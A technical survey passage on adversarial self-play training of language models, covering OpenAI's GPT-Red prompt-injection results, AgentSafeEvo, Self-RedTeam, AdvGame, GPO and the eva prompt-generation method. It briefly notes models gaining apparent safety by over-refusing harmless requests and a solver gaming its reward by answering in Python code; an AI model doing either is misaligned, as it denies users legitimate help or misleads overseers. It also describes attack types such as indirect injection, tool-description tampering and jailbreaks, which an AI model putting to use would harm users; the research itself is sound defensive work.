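The indirect figure for Sol appears in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reports an August update to OpenAI's safety documentation. The two GPT-Red rates are successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender, so they include drafts that had little chance of working. For part of the harder test in the last row, Wallace and colleagues ranked attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset from each broad type of task, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 generalised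 to these cases to some extent, but an attacker who already had one of the strongest attacks would still have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) follows older, known attacks across several models. The table shows the percentage that each model resisted.

| Place of the attack | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected services, such as email | 64.9 | 97.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
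| Search results and function calls | 42.3 | 56.8 | 69.7 | – | 91.0 |

GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI had trained it to resist injections, but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. But its successors differ from it in many other ways, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from training on such attacks. The link between this training and the improvement is clearer for one class of direct injection that an early version of GPT-Red discovered. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

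OpenAI found no similar improvement against jailbreaks spread over several turns, where GPT-5.6 Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5, but it regards that test as provisional. The result is not surprising, because GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and images than on text injections.

An agent could also become harder to hijack by doing less, so Wallace and colleagues tested for general ability and over-refusal. They report that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. They still write that robustness "remains far from solved", and plan to train stronger attackers and defenders as models and their tasks become more complex.

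### Prompt injection after GPT-5.6

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Figures for two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, come from 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The table converts all the figures to attack success rates.

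| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra improved greatly, but GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly on its predecessor, and GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna on indirect injection. OpenAI may have made the test harder between the two generations. If it didn't, robustness can fall from one generation to the next even when the developer trains for it.

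These tests use the same family of attackers that supplies the training data. As an outside check, Gray Swan, the security company whose researchers led the report on the public competition, tested Astra on 1,810 attacks from its more recent contests. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This improvement is large, but smaller than we would expect from OpenAI's own test. If attempts were independent, a fall from 3.77% to 0.21% per attempt would reduce the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts from 44% to 3%, a factor of about 14. Gray Swan found a reduction by a factor of about 3. Some of the progress may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, although Gray Swan also used different scenarios. OpenAI describes the Astra version in this test as "safeguards-enabled", so training may not explain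 the whole improvement.

### AgentSafeEvo: an attacker that builds the whole task

GPT-Red inserts an attack into a task that someone else has written. So does ARLAS, a 2025 method that trained an attacker and a web agent together. Its attacker learned to plant instructions in what the agent observed during given web tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, argue that this leaves the tasks themselves outside the contest. Their attacker writes the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools return. (This is a different group from the one behind Safety Self-Play, and includes the lead author of MAGIC.)

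The wider role allows six kinds of attack: direct injection, indirect injection, tampering with tool descriptions, supplying false information, inducing harmful use of a tool, and writing a jailbreak as the user. An untrained model can't reliably construct adversarial tasks of these kinds, because the request, the tools and their output have to fit together. Wang and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on about 10,000 adversarial tasks and 10,000 benign ones. The attacker and defender both started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

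In the game that follows, the attacker receives a scenario and an intent, which is benign in half of the cases, and writes several versions of a task. The defender attempts each version $K$ times. A larger Qwen model judges whether each attempt $\tau_j$ was safe, and separately whether it met the legitimate part of the request. Each judgement is worth $+1$ or $-1$:

$$R_D(\tau_j)=R_{\text{safety}}(\tau_j)+R_{\text{utility}}(\tau_j),\qquad R_A=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_D(\tau_j)$$

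An agent that safely ignores an injection scores 2 if it completes the user's task and 0 if it abandons the task. If the whole request is harmful, a safe refusal scores 2. The attacker's reward $R_A$ is the negative of the defender's average score, so this game, unlike most of GPT-Red's, is zero-sum.

### Extra weight for tasks with mixed results

The attacker gets its highest reward from a task on which the defender fails every time. Such a task teaches the defender nothing, because GRPO gets no signal from attempts that all have the same score. Wang and colleagues therefore give tasks more weight when the defender's results vary. For task $i$ in a group from the same starting scenario, the weight is

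$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_k|\sigma_k-\bar\sigma|}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, $\bar\sigma$ is the average of these deviations across the group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. The program multiplies both players' advantages by $w_i$. If every task in the group has the same spread, all the weights are 1.

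The following example has three tasks, four attempts at each and $\lambda=0.5$:

| Defender's rewards | Standard deviation | Attacker's reward | Weight | Attacker's advantage, before → after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0 | +2 | 0.75 | +0.98 → +0.74 |
| −2, −2, −2, +2 | 1.73 | +1 | 1.50 | +0.39 → +0.59 |
| +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0 | −2 | 0.75 | −1.37 → −1.03 |

The impossible task still has the highest advantage, so the attacker favours it, but the gap between it and the difficult task shrinks from 0.59 to 0.15. The defender learns only from the difficult task, and the weight makes that update 50% larger.

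The weight changes the size of an update but not its direction, so if a task with mixed results earns the attacker less than the group average, the weighting makes the attacker avoid such tasks more strongly. Spread in the scores is also an imperfect sign that the defender can learn something, because a judge that scores similar attempts inconsistently would produce it too.

Wang and colleagues tested this weighting by training both players in every run and varying only which of them used the weights. The ALFWorld and ToolHop columns measure general ability, with ALFWorld testing planning in a simulated environment and ToolHop testing questions that require several tools. The other two columns show attack success rates on safety benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

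| Weighting applied to | Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | Attack success, MSB | ALFWorld | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 22.9 | 32.9 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
| Attacker only | 14.1 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 40.8 |
| Defender only | 15.5 | 34.9 | 34.3 | 40.6 |
| Both players | 17.8 | 31.3 | 43.7 | 48.0 |

Weighting both players improved every result over no weighting. Weighting only the attacker made the agent safest but made it worse at planning than no weighting did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a shared weight coordinates the tasks the attacker writes with what the defender learns from them. The main benefit of sharing the weight is greater competence, since weighting the attacker alone made the agent safer.

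### AgentSafeEvo's results

Wang and colleagues compared the full method with two defences that leave the agent's weights unchanged. Spotlighting marks tool output as untrusted, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier filters out suspected prompt injections. The AgentHarm score measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests. The other figures are percentages.

| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | Spotlighting | Prompt Guard 2 | AgentSafeEvo |
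|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.1 | 17.8 |
| Harm score, AgentHarm | 50.4 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 6.5 |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 22.2 | 19.3 | 16.4 | 6.2 |
| Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | 53.6 | 57.8 | 47.4 | 66.5 |
| Attack success, MSB | 60.4 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 31.3 |
| Accuracy, ALFWorld | 30.3 | 32.1 | 31.1 | 43.7 |
| Accuracy, ToolHop | 21.8 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 48.0 |
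| Accuracy, BFCL-V3 (function calls) | 66.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 | 66.0 |

The other two defences can't do much on AgentHarm, because its harmful instructions come from the user and these defences only examine tool output. On AgentDojo, the agent completed more of its tasks while attackers succeeded less often, which is the best evidence that it did not become safer by giving up on tasks. However, none of these measures shows how often the agent refuses harmless requests that look harmful. About two thirds of the improvement on ToolHop also appeared with a fixed attacker, so extra practice with tools probably accounts for much of the improvement.

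Wang and colleagues also tested early and late players against each other on 100 scenarios held out of training. After its supervised training, the attacker succeeded against the original defender 55.81% of the time. By the end of the game, it succeeded against that defender 92.59% of the time and against the final defender 49.82% of the time, so the final defender still failed on about half of the tasks the attacker built. Both sides improved in general, since later versions of each did better against every version of the other.

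The attacker also improved against models it had never trained against. Its success rate rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against Llama3.3-70B and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. These rates are not comparable with GPT-Red's, because an attacker that writes the request, the tools and their output has far more control than one that can alter only a single tool response.

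## Whether a learning attacker trains better than a fixed one

Training an attacker alongside the defender takes extra compute and, in most of these methods, a second model. This is worthwhile only if the defender ends up better than one trained against a fixed attacker. The table compares the two approaches in four of the projects described so far. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

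| Method and defender | Fixed alternative | Test | Untrained | Fixed | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | Stored plain requests | WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| | | DAN | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| | | HarmBench | 13.1 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | Attacker trained only on output format | WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| | | DAN | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
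| | | HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| AgentSafeEvo, Qwen3-8B | Attacker frozen after supervised training | Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| | | MSB | 60.4 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-Red (small early runs), a smaller GPT-5 model | Two prompted attackers | Direct injections | – | Less robust | More robust |

Both Self-RedTeam versions include the supervised data. Both AgentSafeEvo versions leave out the extra weight for tasks with mixed results, so they differ only in whether the attacker learned.

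Training against a learning attacker helped in most comparisons, but on WildJailbreak and Agent-SafetyBench, training against a fixed one alone achieved 64% to 87% of the total fall in attack success.

### What "fixed" means in each comparison

The Self-RedTeam comparison is the least informative about learning, because its fixed side has no attacker. Liu and colleagues describe the fixed run as training on static attacks, but its prompts are the plain harmful and benign requests that self-play uses as seeds. In self-play, an attacker rewrites half of these requests before the defender answers. The WildJailbreak test consists of disguised requests, so practice on any disguised requests should help, whether or not the model writing them is learning. A run in which the untrained model rewrote the seeds would separate the effect of this practice from the effect of the attacker's learning, but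 the published ablations don't include one.

Attack success on WildJailbreak was lower after self-play than after training on fixed prompts. The gap was 4.5 to 19.2 percentage points, depending on the model, when training included supervised data, and 16 to 28 points when it did not. The smallest gap, on Llama-3.1-8B, may be noise, since eight checkpoints of the self-play method on a Llama model varied by about 8 points around their average. In all ten comparisons, the self-play models also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, by 0.5 to 10 points, so some of their resistance may be greater caution.

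Wen and colleagues' MAGIC showed the reverse pattern. Its version without an attacker resisted WildJailbreak better than the full method but refused far more disguised harmless requests, so attack success alone isn't enough to judge whether an attacker helped.

AdvGame's fixed attacker writes new attacks during training, but Paulus and colleagues trained it to produce output in the right format, not to break the defender. Letting the attacker learn to attack halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and cut it by about a third on DAN, with almost no change in answer quality on Arena-Hard. AdvGame's use of a judge that compares answers and its use of averaged weights both had larger effects than training the attacker.

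AgentSafeEvo provides the cleanest test. Wang and colleagues use two attackers that start from the same supervised training and write new tasks throughout, but they freeze one and let the other keep learning. Attack success was lower against the agent trained with the learning attacker, by 8.1 points on Agent-SafetyBench and 5.8 on MSB. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 2.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That agent also planned more accurately in ALFWorld, scoring 36.7% compared with 30.9%.

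The full AgentSafeEvo method does better still on Agent-SafetyBench, at 17.8%, but 5.1 points of its 13.2-point lead over the fixed attacker come from the task weights. The AgentHarm score was 30.0 with the fixed attacker and 6.5 with the full method, with no separate figure for learning alone. Attack success on AgentDojo was about the same for both (6.7% and 6.2%).

For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues compared self-play with two frozen attackers. One was a prompted model that wrote attacks without trying them first, and the other could test and refine its attacks on the defender. The second is partly adaptive, because it responds to the current defender even though its weights stay the same. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust defender, though OpenAI published the result only as a plot. Most of the test attacks came from OpenAI's own trained attackers, so the tests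 may favour a defender trained against one.

In all four comparisons, the fixed opponent is also a weak one. AgentSafeEvo's frozen attacker, for example, was much less successful against the original defender than the final attacker from the full method. The benefit could therefore come from the attacker's strength rather than its adaptation. To separate the two effects, a developer could train an attacker to full strength, freeze it, and train a new defender against it. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5.6, which became much more robust after learning from the finished GPT-Red, but OpenAI reports no version trained against an attacker that was still learning.

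### Variety and difficulty of attacks

The usual explanation for why self-play helps is that it keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues tested this by comparing a self-play attacker with one trained against a frozen defender. They sampled about 250 attacks from each near the end of training, using the same seeds, and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used one tactic, placing the request in a detailed narrative, in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

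They summarised the spread with Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad \text{effective number of tactics}=2^H$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have $H=2$ and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the attacker with the frozen defender. The self-play attacker was still far from covering all 35 tactics, as three of them made up 82% of its attacks.

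A frozen defender makes this collapse likely, because a tactic that works once keeps working. The attacker facing the frozen defender also won partly by departing from its task. The share of its rewrites that kept the seed's harmful or benign label dropped to about 60%.

This experiment shows that a learning attacker benefits from a learning defender, but not why a defender would need a learning attacker. None of the fixed attackers in the first table had trained to beat a frozen defender, so that kind of training could not have narrowed them to one tactic. Liu and colleagues' untrained attacker scored 0.832 on a measure of how much attacks differ in meaning, and their self-play attacker scored 0.866, only 4% higher.

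They also report that self-play attacks became harder for the untrained model to predict. Its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, was 8.6 on its own attacks and 24.7 on those from the full method. The main text gives 8.6 as the figure for the attacker with the frozen defender, but the appendix shows that it is for the untrained model. Almost any training that changed how the attacker writes would raise this perplexity, so the increase is weak evidence for self-play in particular.

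More varied attacks didn't always produce a more resistant defender, either. Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks, but on three of the five models its defender resisted WildJailbreak better than the defender trained with hidden reasoning, although it also refused more harmless requests. Self-play also doesn't guarantee varied attacks, as OpenAI's early runs with a single defender showed.

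The difficulty of the attacks may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' run on fixed prompts, the defender quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its training prompts and could then learn little more from them about resisting harm. A learning attacker can keep finding prompts that the defender sometimes gets wrong. AgentSafeEvo's task weights favour tasks with mixed results, so their benefit supports this explanation.

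### The cost of self-play

Liu and colleagues timed Self-RedTeam's self-play training and training on fixed prompts, both without supervised data. On Llama-3.1-8B, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes and fixed prompts took 1 hour 51 minutes. On Qwen2.5-7B, the times were 2 hours 14 minutes and 1 hour 33 minutes. They put the increase at 44% to 48%, close to the 50% increase in training samples. When both versions included supervised data, the difference disappeared on Llama but was still 15% on Qwen. Self-play needed no extra GPU memory.

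The defender may have improved simply because the additional samples gave it more text to train on. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds, so every 100 seeds yield 100 answers and 50 attacks, and the additional samples are probably those attacks. If so, the defender role gets no more practice than it does with fixed prompts, although the weights it shares with the attacker get more training. A run on fixed prompts with the same amount of compute would be a fairer comparison.

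When the attacker and defender are separate models, a fixed attacker can save less compute than it seems to. The fixed attackers in AdvGame and AgentSafeEvo still write new attacks throughout training, so freezing them saves at most the compute used to update them. GPT-Red took far more compute to train, but a finished attacker can supply training data for more than one later model, which spreads that compute across them.

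Apart from OpenAI's runs, these comparisons all use models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With larger models, self-play might help less because the defender generalises better from fixed attacks, or more because the attacker finds better attacks.

### Testing with attackers that adapt

The published comparisons use stored attacks and tasks, so they provide little evidence of how a model would do against an opponent who studies it and changes approach. For example, the version of HarmBench that Liu and colleagues used contains 1,500 attacks from 15 methods, ten of which tailor each attack to a particular model. The attacks were written for 22 older models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, not the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models under test.

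Paulus and colleagues also attacked their finished defenders. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of attack at once. The last column shows how often at least one of ten attacks from AdvGame's trained attacker works.

| Defender | Stored HarmBench attacks | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
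| Untrained | 31.6 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |

Self-RedTeam cut the success of the stored attacks by 47% but that of PAIR by only 17%. AdvGame cut both by about 85%. Because the gap between the two tests depends on the method, testing only with stored attacks could overstate or understate the difference between training against a learning attacker and training against a fixed one.

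In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that defences that look strong against fixed attacks can fail against attackers that adapt to them. Yet neither Liu and colleagues nor Paulus and colleagues report adaptive attacks on the defenders they trained against fixed attackers. Wang and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of self-play against each other, but left out the defender trained against the frozen attacker.

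A fair test would train two defenders with the same computing budget, one against a learning attacker and the other against a frozen copy of it. Researchers would then train a new attacker against each defender and compare how many attempts each attacker needed to succeed. If self-play teaches general resistance, the new attacker should need more attempts against the self-play defender. If self-play mainly makes the defender familiar with more attacks, its lead on stored benchmarks should shrink or disappear.

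## Generating harder prompts for general helpfulness

The attackers described so far search for prompts that make a model misbehave. In eva, the creator instead finds and rewrites ordinary requests that the solver can learn from, whatever their subject. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted the method in November 2024 and describe it in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*.

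### Why eva uses regret

An attacker's reward doesn't suit this purpose. If a creator earned more whenever the solver did badly, it would do best by asking for something impossible, such as next week's lottery numbers. Ye and colleagues reward the creator for regret instead, which is the gap between the best reward a model could earn on a prompt and the reward the solver earns now:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_\phi,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

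Here $\pi_\phi$ is the creator's distribution over prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the solver and $\pi^*$ is the best possible solver. The creator tries to maximise this quantity and the solver tries to minimise it. The following made-up rewards show how the two incentives differ:

| Prompt | Best possible reward | Solver's reward | Regret | Creator's pay if rewarded for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
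| Hard but solvable | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Impossible | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

At an equilibrium of the regret game, the solver would minimize its worst-case regret, at least locally. But eva only approximates the game, so its solver has no such guarantee.

### Estimating regret from a few answers

Nobody knows the best possible reward on an open-ended request. Ye and colleagues therefore sample several answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ from the solver, score them with a reward model, and treat the best of them as a stand-in for the ideal answer. They use one of two estimates:

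$$\max_i r(x,y_i)-\min_i r(x,y_i)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_i r(x,y_i)-\frac1n\sum_i r(x,y_i)$$

If three answers earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the gap is 0.6 between best and worst, or 0.3 between best and average. If they earn 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, the gaps are only 0.02 and 0.01, so the model can learn almost nothing from the prompt. Three equally bad answers would also give a small gap, so the estimate screens out impossible prompts too.

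The regret estimate also screens out some useful prompts. If the solver could learn to answer a prompt but hasn't yet produced a good answer to it, the true regret is large but the estimate is close to zero. The creator can identify a prompt as solvable only if the solver already succeeds on it some of the time.

Both estimates measure the spread of a reward model's scores, and errors in those scores also create spread, as with AgentSafeEvo's task weights. Suppose six answers are equally good, but the reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each score. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 0.25, and eva will treat the prompt as informative. The solver will then train to prefer one answer over another that is just as good.

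Reward models have trouble scoring responses to some prompts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, reports that a reward model with 8 billion parameters couldn't reliably score responses to the prompts in HelpSteer3. During training on these prompts, reward rose slowly while the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. The reward model was also unreliable on requests with complex constraints, and adding constraints is one way eva makes prompts harder. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten prompts may fall outside what their reward model can judge, and suggest continuing to train it alongside the solver.

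### One round of eva

The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-9B and prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset written mostly by people. After an ordinary first round of DPO, a round of eva has five steps:

1. The solver writes six answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and a reward model scores them.
2. The program calculates the gap between the best and worst answer to each prompt. It then draws a quarter of the prompts at random, giving those with larger gaps a greater chance.
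3. A language model rewrites each chosen prompt four times. It may add a constraint, ask for more depth or more steps of reasoning, replace general terms with specific ones, or create a new prompt inspired by the old one.
4. The program builds a new training set, with 80% of its prompts from the rewritten set and 20% from the original one.
5. The solver writes six answers to each new prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the best of them to the worst.

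Ye and colleagues don't train eva's creator because training it directly could make the process unstable. The creator is instead a rule for choosing prompts plus a fixed set of rewriting instructions. Their software could use Gemma or the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the rewriting. Where it used Gemini, the solver may have benefited from a stronger model's prompts.

An online version updates the prompts during training instead of between rounds. From each batch of eight prompts, it takes the four with the largest gap between best and average, writes four variants of each, and stores them in a buffer. Later batches draw half their prompts from the buffer and half from the original data, until the original data runs out.

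### What the headline gains compare

In their main results, Ye and colleagues raised the Arena-Hard score from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO, and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO, an online reinforcement learning method. They presented the 62.4% score as surpassing Claude 3 Opus and catching up with Gemini 1.5 Pro, both far larger models of the time. Older versions of GPT-4 served as judge and opponent, so the scores are of little use for comparison with current models, but more useful for comparisons within the experiment. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in this table are adjusted for answer length.

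| Method | Training prompts | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| DPO, one round | 10,000 human | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| DPO, second round | 10,000 new human | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| DPO, second round | 10,000 from eva | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| RLOO | 10,000 human | 52.6 | 54.2 |
| RLOO with eva | 10,000 in total | 57.3 | 55.0 |
| RLOO with eva | 30,000 in total | 62.4 | 61.0 |
| RLOO | 60,000 human | 62.7 | 62.9 |

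The headline DPO result compares a model after one round of training with the same model after two. A second round on new human prompts scored only 0.3 points below eva. That difference is negligible, because Arena-Hard has 500 questions and a win rate near 60% therefore has a standard error of roughly 2 points. With three other methods that train on preference pairs, eva beat new human prompts by 1.2 to 6.1 points. These results are evidence that eva can replace a fresh batch of human prompts in this round, and sometimes improve on one.

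Longer answers may account for some of the DPO gain. The average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 651 to 733 tokens in the eva round. On AlpacaEval 2, the unadjusted win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 0.3 points. The online gain is more convincing because it is almost 7 points after the length adjustment.

In the headline result for online training, the eva run also trained for longer, on 30,000 prompts instead of 10,000. When both runs used 10,000 prompts, eva's advantage on Arena-Hard was 4.7 points. With 30,000, eva nearly matched a run on 60,000 human prompts. Ye and colleagues don't report a run on 30,000 human prompts, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from longer training.

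Further rounds brought smaller gains. With 10,000 prompts per round, the model trained with eva reached 62.0% in the third round and 62.2% in the fourth, while the model trained on human prompts reached 61.2% in the third. With 20,000 per round, the eva model rose slowly to 61.4%, while the human-prompt model fell from 53.2% to 46.8%. Ye and colleagues suspect that the human-prompt model was losing its ability to learn, but that doesn't explain why training on human prompts kept improving the model in the smaller rounds.

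### Choosing, rewriting and ordering prompts

To test the regret estimate, Ye and colleagues changed only how the program chose which prompts to rewrite. All of these runs started from the DPO model that scored 51.6%.

| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Large gap between best and worst answer | 60.1 |
| Large gap between best and average | 60.0 |
| Large gap between best and second best | 60.0 |
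| High average reward | 58.5 |
| None (all equally likely) | 57.5 |
| Low average reward | 56.7 |
| High variance in reward | 54.8 |
| Small gap between best and worst | 52.3 |

Choosing prompts uniformly still gained 5.9 of the 8.5 points, so most of the improvement came from another round of training on rewritten prompts. The remaining 2.6 points are close to the sampling error, and Ye and colleagues used a single random seed. The last row is stronger evidence for the estimate, because favouring prompts with small gaps removed almost all of the round's benefit even though the model trained on just as many prompts.

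The poor result for variance is puzzling. With six answers, the standard deviation is always roughly 30% to 50% of the gap between best and worst, so the two measures should largely agree on which prompts have the most spread. Variance may do worse because it squares the difference. A prompt with twice the gap gets about four times the weight, so the program draws repeatedly from a small group of extreme prompts, which may be the ones the reward model scores most erratically.

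Rewriting the prompts also mattered. When the program chose prompts by their gap but didn't rewrite them, the score was 55.3%, although that run also trained on a smaller set. The rewriting instructions affected the score as much as the choice of prompts did. Scores ranged from 57.2% to 60.6% across four sets of instructions, and the highest came from simply instructing the program to make prompts more complex.

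Ye and colleagues describe eva as creating a curriculum. Over three rounds, the prompts' complexity, as rated by Gemini, rose from 2.90 to 3.98 out of 5, mostly in the first round, and a growing share of them were about mathematics and programming. But the order of training made little difference. Training the original model on the human and rewritten prompts together gave 59.8%, against 60.1% for training on them in sequence. Taking the prompts with the largest gaps first, instead of using weighted random sampling, gave 59.5%.

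The shift towards mathematics also did not make the DPO model better at it. Its answers received higher ratings from another model after the eva round, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 24.6% to 24.3%.

### GPO: rewarding failure in safety training

Five months before eva, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, had proposed a method with a learning prompt-writer, called GPO. It trains two separate copies of Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on the objective

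$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

The attacker $\mu$ looks for prompts on which the defender $\pi$ earns a low reward $r$. The diversity term $R_{\text{div}}$ also rewards the attacker for prompts that share fewer phrases and less meaning with earlier ones. Training alternates between 200 steps for the defender and 400 for the attacker.

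Ye and colleagues criticize this kind of objective because it can lead to unsolvable prompts. This is not much of a problem in GPO's experiments, where the reward is the probability a classifier assigns to the answer being safe. The defender can get a reward close to 1 on any prompt by refusing, so the best possible reward is almost the same for every prompt. Regret is then about $1-r$, where $r$ is the defender's reward, and the prompts with the lowest reward also have the highest regret. General requests have no such fallback answer, so it matters much more whether the objective targets failure or regret.

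The table gives GPO's attack success rates in percent. The last column uses kinds of jailbreak that Zheng and colleagues held out of training.

| Training | Anthropic's red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat | Held-out jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 23.4 |
| RLHF on fixed prompts | 10.9 | 8.3 | 24.1 | 16.7 |
| GPO without the diversity term | 9.3 | 7.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
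| GPO | 4.5 | 3.4 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

A learning attacker alone improved on fixed prompts by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, and adding the diversity term gained another 4 to 8. Without that term, the attacker tended to write very toxic prompts that all followed one pattern. The classifier Llama Guard scored the tests, and Zheng and colleagues also name it as a source of the training reward, so the improvements may be somewhat inflated.

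Zheng and colleagues prove that GPO approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. The proof assumes that each player finds its best update exactly. It applies only to the average of the models from every round, while in practice developers keep the last model. The paper leaves helpfulness to future work.

### Rewarding failure on ordinary requests

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a single 3-billion-parameter Llama model to both create and answer general requests, starting with no training prompts. The creator writes a request and the solver answers it several times. The creator's reward is the negative of the solver's average reward, so it earns more when the solver does worse.

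The creator's requests moved towards impossible tasks, as one would expect from Ye and colleagues' argument. After 500 steps it produced a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000 it produced a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank. In some runs the game eventually degenerated, and with one reward model the solver began answering most requests in Python code because that scored well.

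Kuba and colleagues dealt with this by having a frozen copy of the original model rate each exchange out of seven for the clarity of the request and the usefulness of the answer. Both players gain from a high rating, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The creator now gets the highest reward when the reward model gives the answers low scores and the frozen copy rates the exchange highly. A clear, difficult request can have that effect, but so can an error by either the reward model or the frozen copy.

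On AlpacaEval, the model trained with this extra rating won 40.6% of comparisons with the original model. The version without it won 40.1%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning on an existing set of prompts won 40.9%. Ties count separately in these figures, so the original model would win about 33% of the time against itself. Self-generated prompts worked about as well as the existing set. The extra rating prevented breakdowns but hardly changed the win rate.

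### Testing eva with written criteria

Instead of a reward model's single score, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, used a rubric for each prompt, a list of criteria $r_k$ with weights $w_k$ that sum to 1. A language model judges the answer on each criterion separately, and the reward is

$$s(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,J(y\mid x,r_k)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 100. The researchers rebuilt eva in this setting and compared it with their own method, which changes prompts less. At the start of each pass through the data, a tutor model reads two of the solver's answers to each prompt. If it can't tell them apart in quality and neither has a serious weakness, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. Otherwise it leaves the prompt alone. Because the original text and criteria stay in place, an answer to the harder prompt must still satisfy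 the easier one.

The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-8B served as both tutor and judge. Training used 4,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows the average score across three tests of how well a model follows complex instructions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
| Fixed prompts and rubrics | 50.5 |
| All prompts rewritten before training | 50.2 |
| Fixed prompts, rubrics adapted to the solver | 51.0 |
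| eva | 51.0 |
| Tutor | 52.0 |

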